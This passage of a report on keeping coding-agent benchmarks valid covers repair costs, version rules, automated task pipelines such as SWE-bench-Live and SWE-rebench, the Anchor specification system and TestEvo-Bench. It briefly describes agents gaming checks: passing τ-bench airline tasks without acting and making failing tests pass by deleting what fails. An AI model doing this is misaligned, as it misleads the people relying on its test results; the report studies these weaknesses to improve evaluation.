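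The estimate depends heavily on the repair time. In the 5% case, ten tasks need repair, which would take less than an hour at SWE-Gym's five minutes each but about 170 hours at TheAgentCompany's 17 hours each. Both per-task times are for building tasks, and a repair could be quicker or slower. None of these projects measured how often a company's changed requirements make tasks invalid, so the records can't show how much work the maintenance that worries Saxena and colleagues involves.

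The formula also leaves out the work of finding invalid tasks. Spending 15 minutes checking each of the 200 tasks every three months would add about 17 hours a month, more than the repairs for dependency drift alone.

### What a revision does to old scores

The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 by 12.1 points, although the agent hadn't improved. Anyone who compared its new score with another agent's score on version 2.0 could have mistaken the effect of the repairs for a large lead. But the agents' ranking barely changed between versions. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) compared 19 agents on both and found a rank correlation of 0.958.

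The move from SWE-bench to Verified had an even larger effect. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of those in Verified with the best harness tested on each. OpenAI attributes part of the rise to an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty.

A revision can also change how agents rank. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a study by Yu, Zhu and colleagues in which stronger tests changed the rankings in 40.9% of cases on SWE-bench Lite and 24.4% on Verified. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Terminal-Bench result, because many agents can swap places with others ranked close to them without lowering the rank correlation much.

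Since version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's version numbers have shown users what to do with old results. The table applies this numbering rule to the online shop's refund task.

| What changes | Example | What to do with old results |
|---|---|---|
| The request, environment or resources | The refund window becomes 14 days instead of 30 | Rerun the agents |
| The grading tests | Someone adds a missing test for day 20 | Regrade the saved answers |
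| Documentation and similar details | Someone corrects the task's description in the catalogue | Keep the results |

A changed requirement normally calls for the most expensive option. Snorkel AI lists the cost of a Terminal-Bench 4.0 run as about $9,600 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $1,300 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Regrading needs only the patches agents have already written, so a company should save them even if it doesn't expect to change its tests.

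Removing tasks changes scores too. An agent that solves 25 of 74 tasks scores 33.8%. If the benchmark's makers then remove two easy tasks that it solved, its score falls to 23 of 72, or 31.9%.

### Collecting new tasks automatically

Zhang and colleagues designed SWE-bench-Live to add new Python tasks without people writing or checking each one. Its pipeline has the following steps:

1. **Find projects.** The pipeline searches GitHub for popular Python repositories and keeps those with enough activity and a suitable licence. In April 2025, this left 2,609 of 8,577 repositories.
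2. **Collect issues.** It looks for reported issues that a pull request resolved, provided the pull request also changed the project's tests.
3. **Build the environment.** An AI agent reads the project's setup instructions, chooses a basic Docker image and installs software until the existing tests run. A second agent checks the result and returns any errors to the first.
4. **Limit the package versions.** During installation, the agent can get only Python packages released by the date of the task's commit. Otherwise, it might install a newer version that breaks the old code.
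5. **Run the tests repeatedly.** The pipeline runs the tests before and after the human fix. It keeps a task only if there is at least one fail-to-pass test and the results are the same every time.

If an issue dates from March 2024 and a library the project uses removed a function in June, the date limit gives the agent the March version of the library. The limit prevents one common form of dependency drift, but it doesn't cover websites and online services.

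The 93 repositories in the first release are less than 4% of the 2,609 that passed the initial filters. Many of the others may have had no suitable recent issues. But the pipeline also excludes projects that the agent can't set up, so its tasks may come from software that is unusually easy to install and test.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar but larger pipeline, which filtered about 450,000 pull requests down to 153,400 candidates. A language model read each project's files and wrote up to three sets of installation instructions, which it could correct using the error messages. The model produced working instructions for at least one task in 31% of the repositories. The pipeline then ran the tests, recorded the exact version of every package, and ended with 21,336 tasks, about 14% of the candidates.

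Most of these tasks are for training. Badertdinov and colleagues selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories for their benchmark, and they run every model themselves with the same harness and prompts. Their leaderboard marks a model's results as possibly contaminated if they include tasks older than the model.

Zhang and colleagues planned to update their benchmark monthly, and Badertdinov and colleagues promised continuous updates. Both papers date from 2025, so they can't show whether either group kept its schedule through 2026. Terminal-Bench's record for 2026 is clearer, with releases in May, July and August, but people still write and review its tasks.

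### What new issues leave unsolved

The new tasks come from public projects and may not resemble a company's changed requirements. A company could run a similar pipeline on its own repositories, but the online shop's 14-day refund rule would become a task only after a developer had implemented it and changed the tests. The January task would stay in the set unless someone removed it.

The pipelines also favour certain kinds of change. SWE-rebench accepts only pull requests that change one to 15 files and are linked to at most one issue. A platform migration like Microsoft's, which took about 32 pull requests per service, would be missing or appear as a few disconnected pieces.

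The tests still come from the developer's pull request, so they can have the same faults as SWE-bench's. The Pylint task, for example, could easily get through an automated pipeline, no matter how many times the pipeline ran the tests.

Badertdinov and colleagues also tried to automate the quality check. They trained a model on the human reviews from SWE-bench Verified and tested it on 413 other examples. The last column shows the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, calculated from the example counts they report.

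| Question | Trained model | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the request clear? | 79% | 80% |
| Would the task take more than an hour? | 81% | 76% |
| Do the tests check the fix fairly? | 67% | 56% |

The trained model is no more accurate at judging whether a request is clear than always giving the same answer, although it may still identify some unclear requests, which a constant answer never would. It does better at judging the tests but gets one in three wrong. Its labels could help a person decide which tasks to check first, but they are too unreliable to replace that check.

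Updates also make scores harder to compare. An agent tested in March and another tested in June may face different tasks, and the June set could be easier. The best agent's success rate changed only modestly across five quarters in Zhang and colleagues' data, which is reassuring, but they checked only one combination of model and harness.

When a model is new, there are also few tasks that are certain to be newer than its training data. If a benchmark adds 50 tasks a month and the model solves half, the margin of error after one month is about 14 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50)). After six months and 300 tasks, it is about six points, but by then the company may already be choosing between newer models.

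### Keeping a fixed core

A benchmark can combine fresh tasks with comparable scores by keeping some tasks unchanged and regularly replacing the rest. The online shop might keep a core of 150 tasks and replace another 50 every three months.

Suppose that agent A solves 30 of the 50 new tasks in March, and agent B solves 27 of the next 50 in June. To compare them, the shop runs A on the June tasks, and A solves 22. B therefore did better on the same tasks, and its score was probably lower than A's March score because the June set was harder. If A is no longer available, the shop can still compare both agents' scores on the core.

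The January refund task could stay in the core, while the change to 14 days would go into the replaceable part. When choosing an agent for current work, the shop should give more weight to the replaceable part, although 50 tasks can reliably show only large differences between agents.

The core still has the usual problems of a fixed benchmark. If the shop has to replace a core task, it should run at least one old agent on the new version to learn how much of any later change in scores comes from the replacement.

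Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* recommends making small, frequent updates and reusing or regrading old results where possible. More updates create more opportunities for mistakes, and a reviewer for the benchmark argues in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that continuous benchmarks need continuous quality checks.

### One specification for the request and the grader

Rana and Ivanov designed the Anchor system to prevent mismatches between a request and its tests. A business expert describes how a type of work should be done, and an engineer turns the rules into a mathematical problem. For each set of quantities, prices and deadlines, a solver program either rejects the task or proves which result is best. Anchor then generates the request, starting data, reference solution and grader from that one specification.

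For example, two customers might each order 10 units of a product when the warehouse has only five. Two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and delivery time. The solver calculates the lowest possible cost, and the grader accepts any plan that achieves that cost and follows the rules, so an agent doesn't lose credit for choosing a different supplier from the one in the reference solution.

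Rana and Ivanov used Anchor to create 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and invoices. On every task, the reference solution received full marks and an agent that did nothing received zero. The second check is useful because, according to a finding they cite, an agent could pass 38% of the airline tasks in an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, without doing anything.

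Ten experts spent about 40 hours on interviews and reviews, or about eight minutes for each of the 300 tasks. This excludes the engineering work of writing the specifications and the software that turns them into tasks. The tasks come from only 29 patterns, so they are less varied than 300 separately written ones would be.

If a rule changes, an engineer can edit the specification and generate the tasks again. Generating all 300 took about 11 minutes. In the refund example, this would update the request and the tests together, so code written for the 14-day rule wouldn't be graded by the 30-day rule. Rana and Ivanov describe the method as a way to correct errors in tasks, and they don't report trying it with a changed company rule.

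Anchor can create a task for a requirement that nobody has implemented yet, because it calculates the answer from the rules. The document-based pipeline at Microsoft cannot do this, because it needs at least one service that developers have already changed.

But this method works only when engineers can express the rules precisely and a program can check the final records. The agents in this experiment managed business records and did not change source code. A solver can find the cheapest set of orders, but it can't write the reference patch for a new login system. If the expert forgets a rule, such as an exemption for certain customers, the request, solution and grader can all be consistent with each other and still be wrong.

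### Whether agents can update the tests

If agents could reliably update tests when software changes, the repair time in the upkeep formula would fall. *TestEvo-Bench* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2026) examines this ability with 746 tasks that require writing new tests and 509 that require updating existing ones. The tasks come from the history of open-source Java projects and are dated, so evaluators can select those newer than a model's training data.

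In one update task, developers of a trading program added a date and time to its status report. The old test expected a report without them, so it failed on the new code. The agent has to change the test so that it passes. When an agent writes a new test, the test must also fail on the old code, because a test that passes on both versions doesn't detect the change.

| Harness and model | New tests | Updated tests |
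|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 74.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.5% | 74.6% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.6% | 73.9% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 65.6% |

These models are no longer the newest, so current agents may do better. When writing new tests, the agents most often failed by producing tests that also passed on the old code, which happened in 17 to 20% of cases. Their success on new tests was lower for more recent software changes, while their success on updates was fairly stable over time.

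The cost matters if a company needs many repairs. When the spending limit was $1 per task instead of $3, Claude Code's success rate was 26 percentage points lower for new tests and 31 points lower for updates, while Gemini's fell less.

Passing is a weak standard for an updated test, since an agent can make a failing test pass by removing the part that fails. Wang and colleagues put small deliberate bugs into the changed code to see how much the tests checked. The updated tests that passed detected only about 45% of those bugs.

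TestEvo-Bench also shows the agent which tests to change, whereas a maintainer first has to find them. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026) presents a benchmark that includes this search and divides the problems into three types. In the refund example, they would look like this:

| Test | After the change to 14 days | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 expects "accept" | It fails | Breaking |
| Day 31 expects "refuse" | It passes but no longer checks the limit | Stale |
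| Day 15 expects "refuse" | Nobody has written it yet | Missing |

A team that looks only for failing tests will find the first problem but miss the other two, so its estimate of s in the upkeep formula will be too low.

TestEvo-Bench also treats the new code as correct. That is reasonable for changes developers have already accepted, but someone updating a company's benchmark may have a new rule and no code that implements it. If an agent adjusts the tests to match another agent's faulty code, the benchmark will score that code as correct. Someone who knows the refund policy still has to confirm that a refund request should be accepted on day 14 and rejected on day 15.
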